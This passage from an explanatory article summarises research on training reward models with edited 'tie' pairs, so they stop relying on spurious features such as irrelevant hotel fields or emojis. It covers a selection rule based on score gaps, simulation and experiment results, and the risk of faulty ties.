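Their theory explains why some ties help more than others. For models that score answers with a weighted sum of features, the effect of a small amount of training on one tie is proportional to tanh(m/2) times a second factor, where m is the difference between the model's scores for the two versions. The first factor is zero when the scores are equal and approaches 1 or −1 as the difference grows. The second depends on whether the resulting change in weights reduces the model's overall reliance on spurious features.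 Training on some ties increases that reliance, because lowering the weight on one cue can raise the weight on another that correlates with it. In simulations, the formula correctly predicted the direction of the effect for 99.8% of ties.

Calculating the second factor takes a lot of computation for a large model, so Moya and colleagues also propose choosing the ties with the largest score gaps. They prove that if the differences between the answers follow a certain normal distribution, no other rule based only on the gaps does better on average, at least for small amounts of tie training.

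They tested this on a language model with one billion parameters. In one task, the model recommends one of two hotels. Seven irrelevant fields, such as the age of the building, are associated with the better hotel in training but with the worse one in testing. In the other task, the safer of two answers usually has more emojis in training and fewer in testing. The hotel edit replaces the seven fields, and the emoji edit deletes every emoji.

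| 500 added ties | Hotels | Emojis |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| Largest score gaps | 92.1% | 68.4% |

The 300 hotel ties and 500 emoji ties with the largest gaps each gave better accuracy than 750 random ties. The rule that takes less computation also did about as well as the full calculation on hotels, and better on emojis.

Both edits were nearly perfect because a program can replace a field or delete an emoji without changing anything else. An edit that shortens an answer or makes it less flattering can easily remove something useful. The original would then deserve a higher score, and a good model would give it one. Choosing the pairs with the largest score gaps would favor these faulty ties, and training on them would teach the model to ignore a real difference in quality. Moya and colleagues leave open how to construct reliable ties and how many to use.

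A developer can check for faulty ties by showing a sample of the pairs to people, who should choose each version about half the time if the ties are correct. For example, the people Bharadwaj and colleagues tested usually rejected answers with added jargon, though a developer might well treat them as equal to answers without it. Training on such pairs as ties would teach a reward model to ignore something readers dislike.
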